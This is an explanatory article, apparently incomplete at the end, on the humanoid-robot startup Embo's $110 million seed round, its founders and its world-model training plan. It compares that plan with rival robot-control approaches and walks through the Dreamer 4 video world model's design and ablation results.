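# Embo's $110 million plan to train robots with world models

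## Embo, its founders and the $110 million round

Embo is a San Francisco company building software to control humanoid robots. Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded it. On 23 November 2026 it announced a $110 million seed round (a company's first substantial sale of shares to investors). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the round.

In its launch announcement, Embo (2026) described its product as a "brain" that should let robots work "out of the box" in places they have never seen. Its central part is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next from the robot's observations and actions. Embo plans to train the model on internet video, adapt it with data from its own humanoid robots, and then have it practise in scenarios that it generates itself.

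Embo has published no architecture and no robot results, so nobody outside the company can yet check whether its approach works. The closest thing to a technical description is the founders' earlier research, especially Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. That research shows how a system of this kind can work, but Embo's may turn out quite different.

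### From talks in March to an announcement in November

The technology news site The Information first reported on the company in March 2026. A secondary account from early that month describes talks to raise over $100 million, so the round had not yet closed.

By May, a short company profile on Standout already contained the main elements of the November announcement, which were world models, humanoid robots, new environments and the phrase "out of the box". The profile described the purpose more bluntly, as automating physical labour in industry and in homes. In November, Embo wrote of helping people around the world and making goods and services affordable.

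In September MIT Technology Review put Hafner on its 2026 list of 35 innovators under 35 and profiled him. The list was out by 8 September, when LILA (2026), a company working on AI and automated experiments, announced that one of its staff was on it. AInauten's *This AI entrepreneur is developing agents that can plan ahead* reproduces the opening of the profile, which describes a mostly empty office in San Francisco's SoMa district, with little furniture and no name on the door. The reporter met only one other person there. This suggests that the physical side of the company was at a very early stage a few months before the funding announcement, though a single day's visit is a poor basis for guessing how many people Embo employed.

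Embo's founding date is unclear. Its announcement gave none, and two Chinese reports from 24 November give April 2026, which is a month after The Information's story. The reports are *英伟达投了！华人科学家造具身大脑，融资8亿元* (刘, 2026), written for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, and *英伟达、a16z投了 具身大脑公司Embo完成巨额早期融资* (东方财富网, 2026), which the financial site Eastmoney republished from the newspaper STAR Market Daily.

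Both can be true, since founders often negotiate with investors before they register a company, and April may be the month of registration or the month in which work began. But no source confirms this, and the Chinese reports are not always careful. For example, 东方财富网 converts the $110 million into 733 million yuan, while 刘 converts it into 860 million. Spring 2026 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

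### Who invested, and on what terms

Embo says Andreessen Horowitz led the round, with Khosla Ventures, DST Global and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, also investing. It mentions "other strategic investors" without naming them. Press reports agree on the four, except that some list NVentures, Nvidia's venture arm, in place of Nvidia. These include both Chinese reports cited above and Faisal's *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* (2026). The business news site Jiemian (界面) lists Nvidia, as Embo does, in *机器人AI初创公司Embo完成1.1亿美元种子轮融资，a16z领投、英伟达参投* (2026). NVentures is more specific and probably correct. An investment by a venture arm does not by itself imply a deal to supply chips, and Embo has announced none.

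A fifth name, Striker Venture, appears only in 东方财富网, a secondary source, so the claim is unconfirmed. Striker could be one of the investors that Embo left unnamed, since the lists in 刘 and 界面 both end with a word meaning "and others".

The data provider Dealroom, cited by 东方财富网, ranks Embo's $110 million round in the top 1% of seed rounds by size among American computer-vision startups. 东方财富网 also reports that Embo has no product and credits the founders and their research team with attracting such prominent investors. That seems right, because their track record was most of what Embo had to show at this stage.

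Only the total raised is public. Embo has not said what share of the company the investors received, so its valuation can't be calculated. The valuation after a round equals the money raised divided by the fraction of the company sold. In hypothetical terms, a 10% stake would value Embo at $1.1 billion, and a 25% stake would value it at $440 million.

Andreessen Horowitz made its own case in an essay by Justine Moore, Raghu Raghuram and Matt Bornstein. According to Faisal, the firm sees Embo as a possible "brain for the humanoid workforce", with early uses in manufacturing, moving products and delivering services. It wants the robots to generalize, which means working in situations that were not in their training data, so a robot trained in one kitchen should also work in another. It also wants them to recover when an object slips or a drawer sticks.

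Besides Embo, a16z has invested in Mind Robotics. In *Investing in Mind Robotics*, the firm argued that the companies that last will combine intelligence, hardware and deployment in one industrial platform. Embo talks almost entirely about intelligence, and has not said whether it plans to build robots or sell its software to companies that do.

### The founders and their team

Hafner is the chief executive. 东方财富网 gives his age as 31. His website lists a research master's at University College London and its Gatsby Unit, a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Jimmy Ba, a period as a visiting student with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, six years of internships at Google Brain, and a post as Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind in San Francisco. 刘 credits him with ten years at Google DeepMind, which does not fit well with his own account unless it includes the internships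 at Google Brain, a separate laboratory until Google merged the two in 2023. He had left DeepMind by the time he discussed Dreamer 4 with Chauhan, host of the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, who introduced him as having worked there "until recently".

Hafner's research has consistently built on one idea, that an agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to decide what to do. PlaNet, in 2019, learned to make these predictions from camera images and used them to plan. The first Dreamer, published in 2020, used them for training. Later versions applied the method to Atari games and then to Minecraft, and one of the Dreamer papers appeared in *Nature*. Hafner also lists work on agents that explore and set themselves goals to practise, which is close to what Embo now wants from a robot.

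Most of this work took place in games and simulated environments, which AInauten names as a risk for the company. The exceptions on Hafner's page include a 2018 paper on four-legged robots that learned to move in simulation before running in the real world, and DayDreamer, in which Dreamer learned directly on physical robots. But walking on four legs requires different skills from loading a dishwasher with two hands, and none of the papers he highlights is about a humanoid.

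Yan is the chief technology officer, according to both 刘 and 东方财富网; Embo named neither founder in its announcement. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he worked on VideoGPT, an early model that generates video piece by piece, as a language model generates text. 刘 also credits him with the first model able to take in a million tokens (small units of text or video) at once. Handling long sequences matters for video because a few minutes of it hold far more data than most documents. Before Embo, he worked at Meta, at Google as a part-time student researcher on training methods for long sequences, and at Google DeepMind as a senior research scientist working on scaling up world models for making decisions.

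Before founding the company, he and Hafner wrote the Dreamer 4 paper with Timothy Lillicrap, who had also supervised Hafner's master's research.

Embo hasn't named the rest of its team, but says they have experience from Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's division for advanced AI), Nvidia's Cosmos project, which makes world models for robots and vehicles, Berkeley and MIT. It also says that its people contributed to Diffusion Forcing, a technique for generating sequences such as video in which each frame can carry a different amount of noise during training, and that they have built infrastructure for training across 70,000 GPUs. This is impressive experience for training a large video model, but it is impossible to tell how many of them have kept a fleet of robots running.

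### The plan, with a mug and a dishwasher

Suppose a humanoid robot has to take a mug off a kitchen table and put it in the dishwasher. Many times a second, its software receives camera images and joint readings and sends commands to the motors. The part of the system that chooses actions based on these observations is called the policy. Researchers write it as π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of each possible action *a* at moment *t*, given all the observations *o* up to that moment.

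Behaviour cloning is one common way to get a policy. A person steers the robot through the task, perhaps hundreds of times, while a computer records the images and the motor commands. Each recording of a task done correctly is called a demonstration, and the policy is then trained to copy the actions in the demonstrations.

A robot policy trained on recorded demonstrations can fail in situations the recordings don't cover. Suppose a wet mug turns in the robot's fingers. The person who made the recordings was skilled and never let that happen, so the policy has no example to copy. It still outputs an action, and the mug can turn further, leaving the robot in a situation even less like its training data. Embo starts from this weakness. It argues that demonstrations can teach repetitive behaviour, but that no collection of them will contain every object and situation a robot meets.

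A world model takes the images so far and a proposed action, such as closing the fingers two centimetres lower, and predicts the images that would follow, which might show the mug lifting or slipping. In the same notation, this is p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ). The policy can then choose another action in response to the predicted image, and the world model can predict the result of that action too. Repeating these steps produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted observations and chosen actions from an attempt that never took place.

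Embo puts its whole recipe into one sentence, which describes a single model that goes through three stages of training.

The model is first "pretrained from scratch at internet scale". Pretraining is the first round of training, on broad data. For Embo this data is video, and the internet has a great deal of video of people picking up, stacking and dropping mugs. A model that predicts such footage well must have learned something about how mugs behave, including in the failures that a careful demonstrator avoids. "From scratch" distinguishes the plan from a rival approach, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts from a model already trained on images and text.

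The model is then "finetuned on robot experience from our humanoid fleet", meaning it is trained further on narrower data for its intended use. Internet videos show human hands and don't record which commands would make a robot do the same thing. Data from Embo's own robots has to supply that connection, so that the model can predict, for example, what a robot's fingers will do to a mug.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error so that it earns more reward, a number that measures success. On a real robot this would take a lot of time and break many mugs. Inside a world model, the policy can try thousands of grips without touching anything, which researchers call imagination training. In many systems, a learned reward model scores each attempt by predicting whether the task is succeeding. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts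 more likely. If the world model wrongly predicts how wet ceramic behaves, the policy will learn grips that work in the model but may fail on real mugs.

Embo's wording is less specific than the press coverage. 刘 writes that pretraining uses robot demonstrations along with video, but Embo mentions only video at that stage. Embo says the second stage uses "experience", which could mean demonstrations, the robot's own attempts (including failed ones), or both. 东方财富网 says Embo developed the humanoids itself, but "our humanoid fleet" could equally well mean robots that the company bought. 东方财富网 and Faisal both say the reinforcement learning takes place inside the world model. That is the natural reading, since Embo writes about practice in "diverse imagined scenarios", but the company has not ruled out practice on real robots as well.

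The announcement's use of the present tense can also mislead. Embo writes that its robot brain "practices" and "pretrains", as though a working system existed. The company may have an early version, but it has not shown one.

### What Embo has not disclosed

| Subject | Public so far | Undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of the round | $110 million in total; four named investors | Valuation, share of the company sold, amount from each investor, names of the others |
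| Staff | Two founders; previous institutions of the team | Headcount, and who else works there |
| Robots | A "humanoid fleet" | Maker, number, type of hands, sensors |
| Model | One unified model for video and movement | Size, architecture, speed on a robot |
| Training data | Internet video and robot experience | Hours of each, sources, rights to the video |
| Customers | Early uses that Andreessen Horowitz expects | Any customer, trial, price or date |
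| Results | A promise to share progress | Any test, on a real robot or in simulation |

Some of these gaps are ordinary. Young companies rarely publish their valuation, and few would expect a company with no product to list customers. The missing robot details matter more for judging the method. A hand with five jointed fingers needs far more numbers to describe each action than a two-fingered gripper does, and data from one kind of hand may help little with another. The model's size affects whether it can run fast enough for a robot to catch a slipping mug. Even one unedited video of a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen would give outsiders evidence about results that the announcement cannot provide.

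## Choosing what kind of model should control a robot

Embo's case for a new kind of model starts from the problem that a robot trained to copy demonstrations is unprepared for situations they don't cover, such as a wet mug. This is broadly right, and the problem gets worse on longer tasks.

For each recorded observation *o* and the action *a* that the person chose, behaviour cloning adjusts the policy to make π(a | o) larger. Image classifiers learn in much the same way. But unlike a classifier's answer, a policy's action changes the model's next input from the robot's cameras, so one mistake makes another more likely.

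As a rough calculation, suppose a policy makes 600 decisions in a one-minute task, ten a second, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each. If the robot could correct every mistake at once, it would spend an average of 0.6 steps off course. If it can never recover, it has a 55% chance of finishing without a mistake and spends an average of about 150 steps off course. In a two-minute task, that average rises to about 500. While mistakes are rare, the average without recovery is roughly εT²/2, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps. It grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the robot more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps after it.

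Real policies do recover from some mistakes, especially if operators record recoveries as well as clean runs. They can also do things nobody meant to teach them. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave examples to the podcaster Patel in September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. One of the company's laundry-folding robots picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. Another time, a shopping bag tipped over and the robot stood it upright. Nobody had set out to collect data for either case, though Levine supposed that an operator had picked up a bag at some point.

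These are a founder's anecdotes about his own robots, but they count against the strongest version of Embo's claim. A policy trained on varied demonstrations can combine parts of them in new ways, though it still needs a lot of data to learn those parts.

### How little robot data there is

Language models were trained on text from the internet, but no similar source of data exists for robots. A useful recording must contain the motor commands as well as the images, and making one requires a robot, an operator and a place to work.

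Xia's *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?* describes LingBot-VLA as one of the largest open releases. It was trained on 20,000 hours of data from robots steered by people, or a little over two years of continuous recording. The robotics company Rhoda pretrains on hundreds of millions of hours of web video, at least 10,000 times as much.

Hours are a crude measure, since most web video has nothing to do with handling objects. Levine preferred to compare Physical Intelligence's data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, and told Patel that it was 10 to 100 times smaller. He also said that nobody knows how much data a general robot needs. In March 2026, Bessemer Venture Partners' *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics* put the industry's total spending on robot data at more than $3 billion within two years.

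The main approaches to controlling robots differ in what they use to make up for this shortage. It is still unsettled which approach is right, and even Embo's lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, calls this an open question in *Investing in Embo*, its note on the round.

### Vision-language-action models

A VLA makes up for missing robot data with knowledge from images and text. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, starts from Gemma, an open language model from Google, as Patel noted in the interview. Levine described two additions, a vision encoder that converts camera images into a form the language model can process and an "action expert" that produces the movements. When told to clean a kitchen, the model can first write out smaller steps, such as picking up the sponge, and then act on them.

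The action expert uses flow matching. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise *z* to get x = τa + (1 − τ)z, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). From x, τ and the robot's observations, the network learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot, it starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps to reach a movement. This allows finer control than picking from a fixed list of actions. But the network is still learning to copy what a person did, so this is behaviour cloning, with the weaknesses described above.

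Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics applies the same general idea to Google's Gemini models. Developers differ over how much of the original model to retrain. Air Street Press' *Embodied AI is hitting its stride* describes "insulated" designs, including π0.5 (π0's successor) and Nvidia's GR00T N1, which keep the vision-language part largely fixed and train a small action expert on a modest dataset. This preserves what the model learned from the web but limits how far robot experience can change how the model represents a scene.

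The main advantage of a VLA is common sense. In Levine's example, a vision-language model can infer from a "slippery floor" sign that someone who walks there might fall, so a robot doesn't have to learn this from experience. Language also gives people an easy way to teach the robot. While working on π0.5, Levine's team found that once the model was good enough, they could improve it by telling the robot what to do next instead of steering its arms.

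But Levine also calls this inherited knowledge "a little bit abstracted". It covers what an object is and roughly where it is, but much less about how a wet mug turns between two fingers. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT goes further in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. He argues that "language is the wrong language for embodied intelligence" because the physical world consists of continuous data, while language consists of discrete tokens. That seems too harsh on VLAs, which already fold laundry, but he does identify what their pretraining lacks.

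VLA developers are also trying to train robots to do more than copy demonstrations. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine wrote that most robot learning systems still rely primarily on demonstrations, and proposed that robots improve from their own experience on the job. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence already uses reinforcement learning for this. So the company agrees with Embo that robots need practice, but wants much of it to happen on real robots.

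Another possibility is to make demonstrations so quick that gaps in the training data matter less. Radical Ventures, an investor in the robotics company Generalist, reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5 can take on a new task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, much as a user puts an example into a chatbot's prompt. If this works for a wide range of tasks, the owner of an unusual dishwasher could show the robot how to load it.

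### Hand-built and reconstructed simulators

Robotics long depended on equations that engineers wrote by hand. The tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025) describes the field's shift to methods that learn from data. Training in a simulator combines both approaches. Engineers supply the geometry of a scene and the equations for motion, friction and contact, and a policy learns by trial and error in the simulation.

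This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* illustrates the appeal of physics simulators with the kind of trick shots people post on TikTok. People could spend six hours trying to get one shot right for a robot to learn from, or the robot could practise in an accurate physics engine. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a scene at once. It also tracks exactly where every object is, so attempts are easy to score and a mug doesn't vanish when the camera turns away.

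A physics simulator requires somebody to build the scene and get the physics right, which is fairly easy for rigid blocks but hard for cloth, liquids and soft fingertips. If the simulated friction is wrong, the policy will learn a grip that depends on the error. Genesis AI, which develops its own physics simulator for training robots, is betting that better engineering can shrink the gap between simulation and reality.

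World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wants to reduce the work of building simulations. Its Marble model generates lasting 3D scenes that users can edit. Artificial Investment's *Checking in on World Models* describes Marble as a product for games and visual effects now and for robotics later. In July 2026 World Labs bought SceniX, a robot-simulation company. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses "real-to-sim-to-real" pipelines, in which developers reconstruct a real place as a simulation, train a robot there and then return it to the real place. Photographs can show a drawer's shape, but they reveal little about how hard a robot must pull to open it.

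World Labs calls its systems world models, and a16z uses the term for the company's newest one, Atlas. But a 3D scene can't predict what an action will do without a physics engine or a learned model of motion.

Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in this approach. *What's In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024) announced the firm's investment in World Labs two years before the Embo round, so its support for Embo is one of several bets on how machines should model the physical world.

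### Models that predict video

A generative video model learns physics from footage, so engineers don't have to write an equation for friction. With action conditioning, its predictions also depend on what the robot does.

Embo belongs in this group because it says its model learns by predicting video. Nvidia's Cosmos, an open model for generating robot training data and environments, belongs here too. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, uses video more directly. Its world model generates a video of the robot doing the requested task, and a second network works out which movements would produce it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt and lets the user move around in it. According to Artificial Investment, Genie 3 can keep that world consistent for a few minutes, and Waymo has finetuned a version to simulate rare driving situations for its robotaxis.

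The main attraction of video models is the amount of video available to train them. Developers can also watch a model's predictions and spot obvious errors, such as a mug passing through a table. Subtler errors, such as slightly too much friction, can produce a convincing video and still teach a policy the wrong grip.

Levine also explained a more basic objection to Patel, using the example of a camera pointed out of the window. A model trained to predict everything in the scene could use all its capacity on how ice particles move in clouds and never learn how the pedestrians behave. Text has less of this problem because the people who wrote it had already picked out what they cared about. Levine thought this helped explain why video prediction, though the older idea, had not yet produced systems with the broad abilities of language models. Princeton's IROM Lab similarly argues that predicting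 every pixel wastes capacity on things a robot never needs to predict.

### Models that predict abstract representations

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that models should not predict pixels. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he is pursuing at AMI Labs, the company he co-founded after leaving Meta.

In a JEPA, an encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, z = E(o). For robot control, a predictor P then estimates the next list from the current one and the robot's action. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the real result:

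‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Because the model never has to redraw the image, the encoder can leave out details such as the clouds. But it can also discard all the information by giving every image the same numbers, which makes the prediction error zero and the encoder useless. This failure is called collapse, and researchers prevent it with extra constraints, such as requiring the numbers to vary from image to image.

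To control a robot, the software can encode a picture of the goal, such as the mug in the dishwasher, and search for actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, controlled robot arms this way.

Predicting less means each prediction takes less computation, which helps when a robot has to compare many possible actions. But people can't check the predictions by looking at them, and an encoder that avoids collapse may still discard information the robot needs. For example, a thin film of water on a mug barely changes the image but matters a lot to the grip. The blog post *What Should a Robot Dream About?* says the open question about encoders trained on appearance is what they miss about contact and force. The same question applies to video models, since cameras don't record force.

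The difference between JEPAs and video models is also smaller than it sounds. Like JEPAs, many video models, including the founders' Dreamer 4, compress each frame and make their predictions in compressed form. Unlike a JEPA's, their compressed form must hold enough detail to reconstruct the picture. Embo hasn't said how much visual detail its model has to reproduce.

### Four uses of a world model

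Two companies can both say they are building world models for robots and still use them for different purposes.

| Use | What it means for the mug | Has Embo announced it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of representations | Developers take a network that has learned about mugs by predicting video and train it to output actions | Yes |
| Generator of training data | The model makes recordings of mugs in many kitchens, and a policy learns from them as it would from real ones | Not as a separate use |
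| Practice ground | The policy tries a grip, the model predicts the result, and the reward changes the policy | Yes |
| Planning at the moment of action | Before moving, the robot's software predicts the results of several grips and picks the best | No |

Embo says that predicting video teaches its model about objects and how tasks unfold (the first row), and that world models provide "a training ground for self-improvement at scale" (the third row). Practice also generates data, but the policy's mistakes affect what comes next, which they don't in a fixed set of generated recordings. The policy can therefore learn to recover from the bad grips that its own actions cause, and only practice directly addresses the compounding errors of behaviour cloning.

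Planning would require the world model to run quickly enough to compare options while the mug is slipping, whereas practice can take place in a data centre before the robot goes to work. But with planning, the robot could pursue a goal that its policy never practised, and the software could make a new plan when the next camera image shows that a prediction was wrong. Hafner has worked on both methods, with PlaNet for planning and Dreamer for practice, so Embo could add planning later.

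### The dispute over surrogate data

Levine's 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* makes the best-known case against relying on substitutes for recordings of a robot doing its job. These substitutes, which he calls surrogate data, include simulations, videos of people, and recordings from handheld grippers. He compares them to a spork, a compromise that is neither a good spoon nor a good fork.

Levine argues that surrogate data helps only where it overlaps with the real task and the model treats the two alike. Suppose a model trains on videos of people lifting mugs and on recordings of a robot with hard metal fingers. A weak model may apply the same lesson to both, but a stronger one can distinguish the human hand from the metal one and may learn separate behaviour for each. The overlap therefore shrinks as models improve. Developers can hide the difference, for example by masking the hands in every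 image, but this also removes information the model needs for precise work. Levine concludes that surrogate data should supplement real robot data but cannot replace it.

This is an argument about how models should behave. One reader who doubted it asked for an experiment showing that more synthetic data makes a VLA worse. Another pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills, which are surrogates for a match. Levine also has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company has invested heavily in real robot data.

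People who train on video reply that video and robot data serve different purposes. AWS, a cloud provider with an interest in large training runs, argues in *World models and the multimodal AI stack rewriting the rules of robotics* that internet video can teach a model how the physical world works. Scarce robot data then only has to cover "the much smaller problem of how that particular machine moves".

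The main question is how much smaller Embo's robot fleet can be. The fleet can be modest if robots can learn most of what they need to know about mugs from video, but if the difficult part is the force at the fingertips, they will still have most of it to learn. One of Levine's readers, who has watched many of Roger Federer's matches and still can't play like a professional, suspected that images leave out too much of what goes on inside the player. Princeton's IROM Lab treats the matter as unresolved, and its research questions include which data actually helps models learn physics.

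Embo's choice of humanoids could help it here. Another reader argued that a robot hand with jointed fingers is closer to a human hand than to a simple gripper. For such a robot, videos of people might be a better substitute than recordings from most existing robots. Whether this helps Embo depends on what kind of hands its robots have, which it hasn't disclosed.

Levine views imagined practice more favourably than his view of surrogates might suggest. He told Patel that experience a system generates for itself adds no new information about the world. If neither the videos nor the robot recordings show how a certain glaze behaves when wet, no number of imagined grips will reveal it. But he also said that such practice lets a system rehearse and work out what would have happened had it acted differently, and that the best source of synthetic experience is probably a very good learned model.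 Embo plans something close to this for its last stage.

Embo describes training on internet video first and robot experience second, an order that fits Levine's views less well. Levine compared learning from video alone to watching sports for a year before finding out that you have to play tennis. Someone who knew about the tennis from the start would have watched differently. He therefore expects models that already control robots to learn more from other data. If 刘 is right that the pretraining also includes robot demonstrations, this objection is much weaker, because the model would be learning to control a robot at the same time as it learned from video.

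## Pretraining a model to predict internet video

Embo's only hint about the design of its first training stage is that its architecture and algorithms can handle "the information density of streaming video". Dreamer 4, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), shows one way to do this.

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, not from general internet video. Hafner and colleagues also trained versions on two small sets of real-world video, 180 hours of a robot and 100 hours of people in kitchens. They list pretraining on internet video as future work. The founders of Embo have therefore proposed Embo's first stage in public but have not yet demonstrated it.

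The Dreamer 4 world model consists of two neural networks. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compresses each video frame, and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next compressed frame.

### Compressing the frames

A Minecraft frame of 640 by 360 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 691,200 numbers, and the game shows 20 frames a second. Dreamer 4's tokenizer reduces each frame to 8,192 numbers, about 84 times fewer. The dynamics model handles them in 256 groups of 32, called tokens.

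The tokenizer has an encoder that compresses the frame and a decoder that redraws it. Training reduces the difference between the original and the redrawn frame, using two measures:

error = (squared pixel difference) + 0.2 × (perceptual difference)

The perceptual part compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures, because these features correspond better to what people notice. The researchers also hid a random share of each frame, up to 90%, from the encoder, so the tokenizer had to reconstruct the missing parts from the rest. They found that this made objects and scenery more consistent in the videos the dynamics model later generated.

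The dynamics model can't recover details that the tokenizer has discarded. The film of water on a mug could be lost at this stage too, because omitting so few pixels adds little to the tokenizer's training loss.

Embo's chief technology officer had worked in the same order four years earlier, compressing video before predicting it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VideoGPT*, argued that neighbouring pixels and frames repeat so much information that predicting all of them wastes computation. Shrinking a video fourfold in height, width and time leaves 64 times fewer positions to predict, so a larger prediction network fits in the same memory. VideoGPT replaced each patch of video with a code from a fixed list, and a network similar to a GPT language model predicted the codes one after another. Most of its clips were 64 by 64 pixels and 16 frames long, and the project needed no more than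 eight GPUs at a time.

Dreamer 4 uses continuous numbers where VideoGPT used a fixed list of codes, and it generates all the tokens of a frame together.

### Turning noise into a frame

After training the tokenizer, the researchers froze it and trained the dynamics model on the compressed frames. This model predicts the next frame from the frames and actions so far. Often more than one next frame is plausible. A grip on a wet mug might hold or slip, for example, and a network that made a single best prediction would tend to produce a blurred average of the two.

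Dreamer 4 avoids this with flow matching, the method that π0 uses to produce movements. Here the software mixes the noise x₀ with a real compressed frame x₁ instead of a demonstrated movement, and τ again runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1:

x(τ) = (1 − τ)·x₀ + τ·x₁

In the basic form of the method, the network f learns the direction x₁ − x₀ by reducing the squared error:

‖f(x(τ), τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To generate a new frame, the software takes steps of size d from fresh noise:

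x(τ + d) = x(τ) + d·f(x(τ), τ)

Suppose a frame were a single number. If the noise is −1 and the correct value is 3, the direction is 3 − (−1) = 4. With four steps of 1/4, each step moves the value by 4 × 1/4 = 1, so it goes from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and then 3.

One step would have worked equally well here, but several are needed when the future is uncertain. Suppose the correct value is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the noise comes from a standard bell curve. At the start, the network can do no better than aim for the average, 2. A single full step from −1 would land on 2, which is never the correct value, like a picture of a mug that has half slipped. With four steps, the network can correct its direction as the value gets closer to one of the possibilities. It ends at 1 in this example, though some other starting values would lead it to 3.

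### Keeping a long prediction stable

In a rollout, each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can go wrong. In ordinary training, a next-frame model always receives real earlier frames, but in a rollout it receives its own predictions, which contain small errors it never met in training. These errors make the next frame worse, and if the video runs for longer than the training clips, it can become incoherent. Behaviour cloning fails in much the same way when a robot drifts away from its demonstrations.

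Many video generators avoid the problem by producing all of a clip's frames together, with the same amount of noise in each. But this sets the clip's length in advance, and a policy training inside the model needs the result of each action before choosing the next.

Diffusion forcing gives every frame its own random noise level during training. In a three-frame clip, τ might be 0.9 for the first frame, 0.3 for the second and 0.6 for the third. The network learns to predict from an imperfect history and can still generate one frame at a time. Chen and colleagues found that their videos stayed stable well beyond the training length, where the comparison methods diverged. Their experiments used a simple recurrent network, while Dreamer 4 applies the idea to a much larger transformer. When Dreamer 4 generates a video, it also adds a little noise to the earlier frames so that small flaws in them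 matter less.

Embo hasn't said which of the technique's authors joined its team.

### Predicting faster, and predicting clean frames

Ordinary models of this type may need 64 or more steps per frame, which is too slow for large-scale practice. Hafner worked on a remedy with Kevin Frans, Pieter Abbeel and Physical Intelligence's Sergey Levine. Their paper, *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* (2024), gives the network the step size d as an extra input.

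For the smallest step size, training works as before. For a larger step size d, the network takes two steps of size d/2 and learns to reach the same place in one step. In the example with two possible values, small steps led from −1 to 1, so an ideal shortcut network taking one full step would predict a direction of 2 and land on 1 instead of the false average.

In practice, shortcut networks don't reach this ideal. The paper reports that one-step images were still worse than those made in many steps. *On the Design of One-step Diffusion via Shortcutting Flow Paths* (Lin, Hu et al., 2025) has since improved one-step generation, though for still images. As a compromise, Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame.

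The other change concerns what the network predicts. The direction x₁ − x₀ contains the random noise x₀, so a network that predicts it has to output fine static along with the picture. In a single image, a trace of leftover static hardly matters. In a long rollout, it can pass from frame to frame and grow. Dreamer 4 therefore predicts the clean frame x₁ directly, and the software works out the direction afterwards:

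direction = (predicted x₁ − x(τ)) / (1 − τ)

In the first example, the value after one step is 0 and τ is 1/4. If the network predicts 3, the direction is (3 − 0) / (3/4) = 4, as before.

The formulas are equivalent, but they train the model differently because an error in the direction equals the error in the clean frame divided by 1 − τ. After squaring, a direction-based score weights the same clean-frame error 100 times as heavily at τ = 0.9 as at τ = 0. Measuring the error on the clean frame removes this imbalance. Hafner and colleagues suspect that clean frames also make better targets because they have more structure than noise, which would leave fewer fine errors to accumulate. Their measurements fit this hypothesis.

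### What each design choice contributed

The researchers started with a plain diffusion-forcing transformer and added their changes one by one. They trained each version for 48 hours and had it generate 1,024 videos of about 20 seconds. They calculated the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how much the statistical features of generated videos differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. They measured speed on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

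| Version (each row adds to the one above) | Frames per second | FVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network predicts the clean frame | 9.1 | 326 |
| Training measures error on the clean frame | 9.1 | 151 |
| Less weight on very noisy frames | 9.1 | 102 |
| Short training clips, with occasional long ones | 9.1 | 80 |
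| Only every fourth layer looks back in time | 18.9 | 70 |
| Three further changes, mainly for speed | 28.9 | 91 |
| 256 tokens per frame, up from 64 | 21.4 | 57 |

Cutting the steps from 64 to 4 made the videos far worse, but shortcut training restored almost all of the lost quality. Predicting the clean frame had little effect until the training error was also measured against the clean frame, which cut FVD by more than half. When the researchers put direction prediction back into the finished design, FVD rose from 57 to 124.

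The later rows show that the team first gave up quality for speed, then used that speed to add detail. The finished model runs slightly faster than Minecraft, so a person can play in it.

Some of the improvement came from fitting more training steps into the same 48 hours. The plain model took 9.8 seconds per step and the final one took 1.7, so the final one could take nearly six times as many. This is an advantage for a company with a fixed budget, but it means the table doesn't separate the merit of each idea from the effect of extra training.

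FVD also misses some failures that matter for a robot. The researchers cut the videos into pieces of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, before comparing them with real ones. A model can score well when each piece looks right, even if a block the player placed five seconds earlier has vanished.

### Sixteen tasks inside the model

A second test addressed this weakness. A human player received a task and a starting picture, then used a mouse and keyboard to try to complete the task inside the world model. The 16 tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, using a furnace, and looking away from an object and back.

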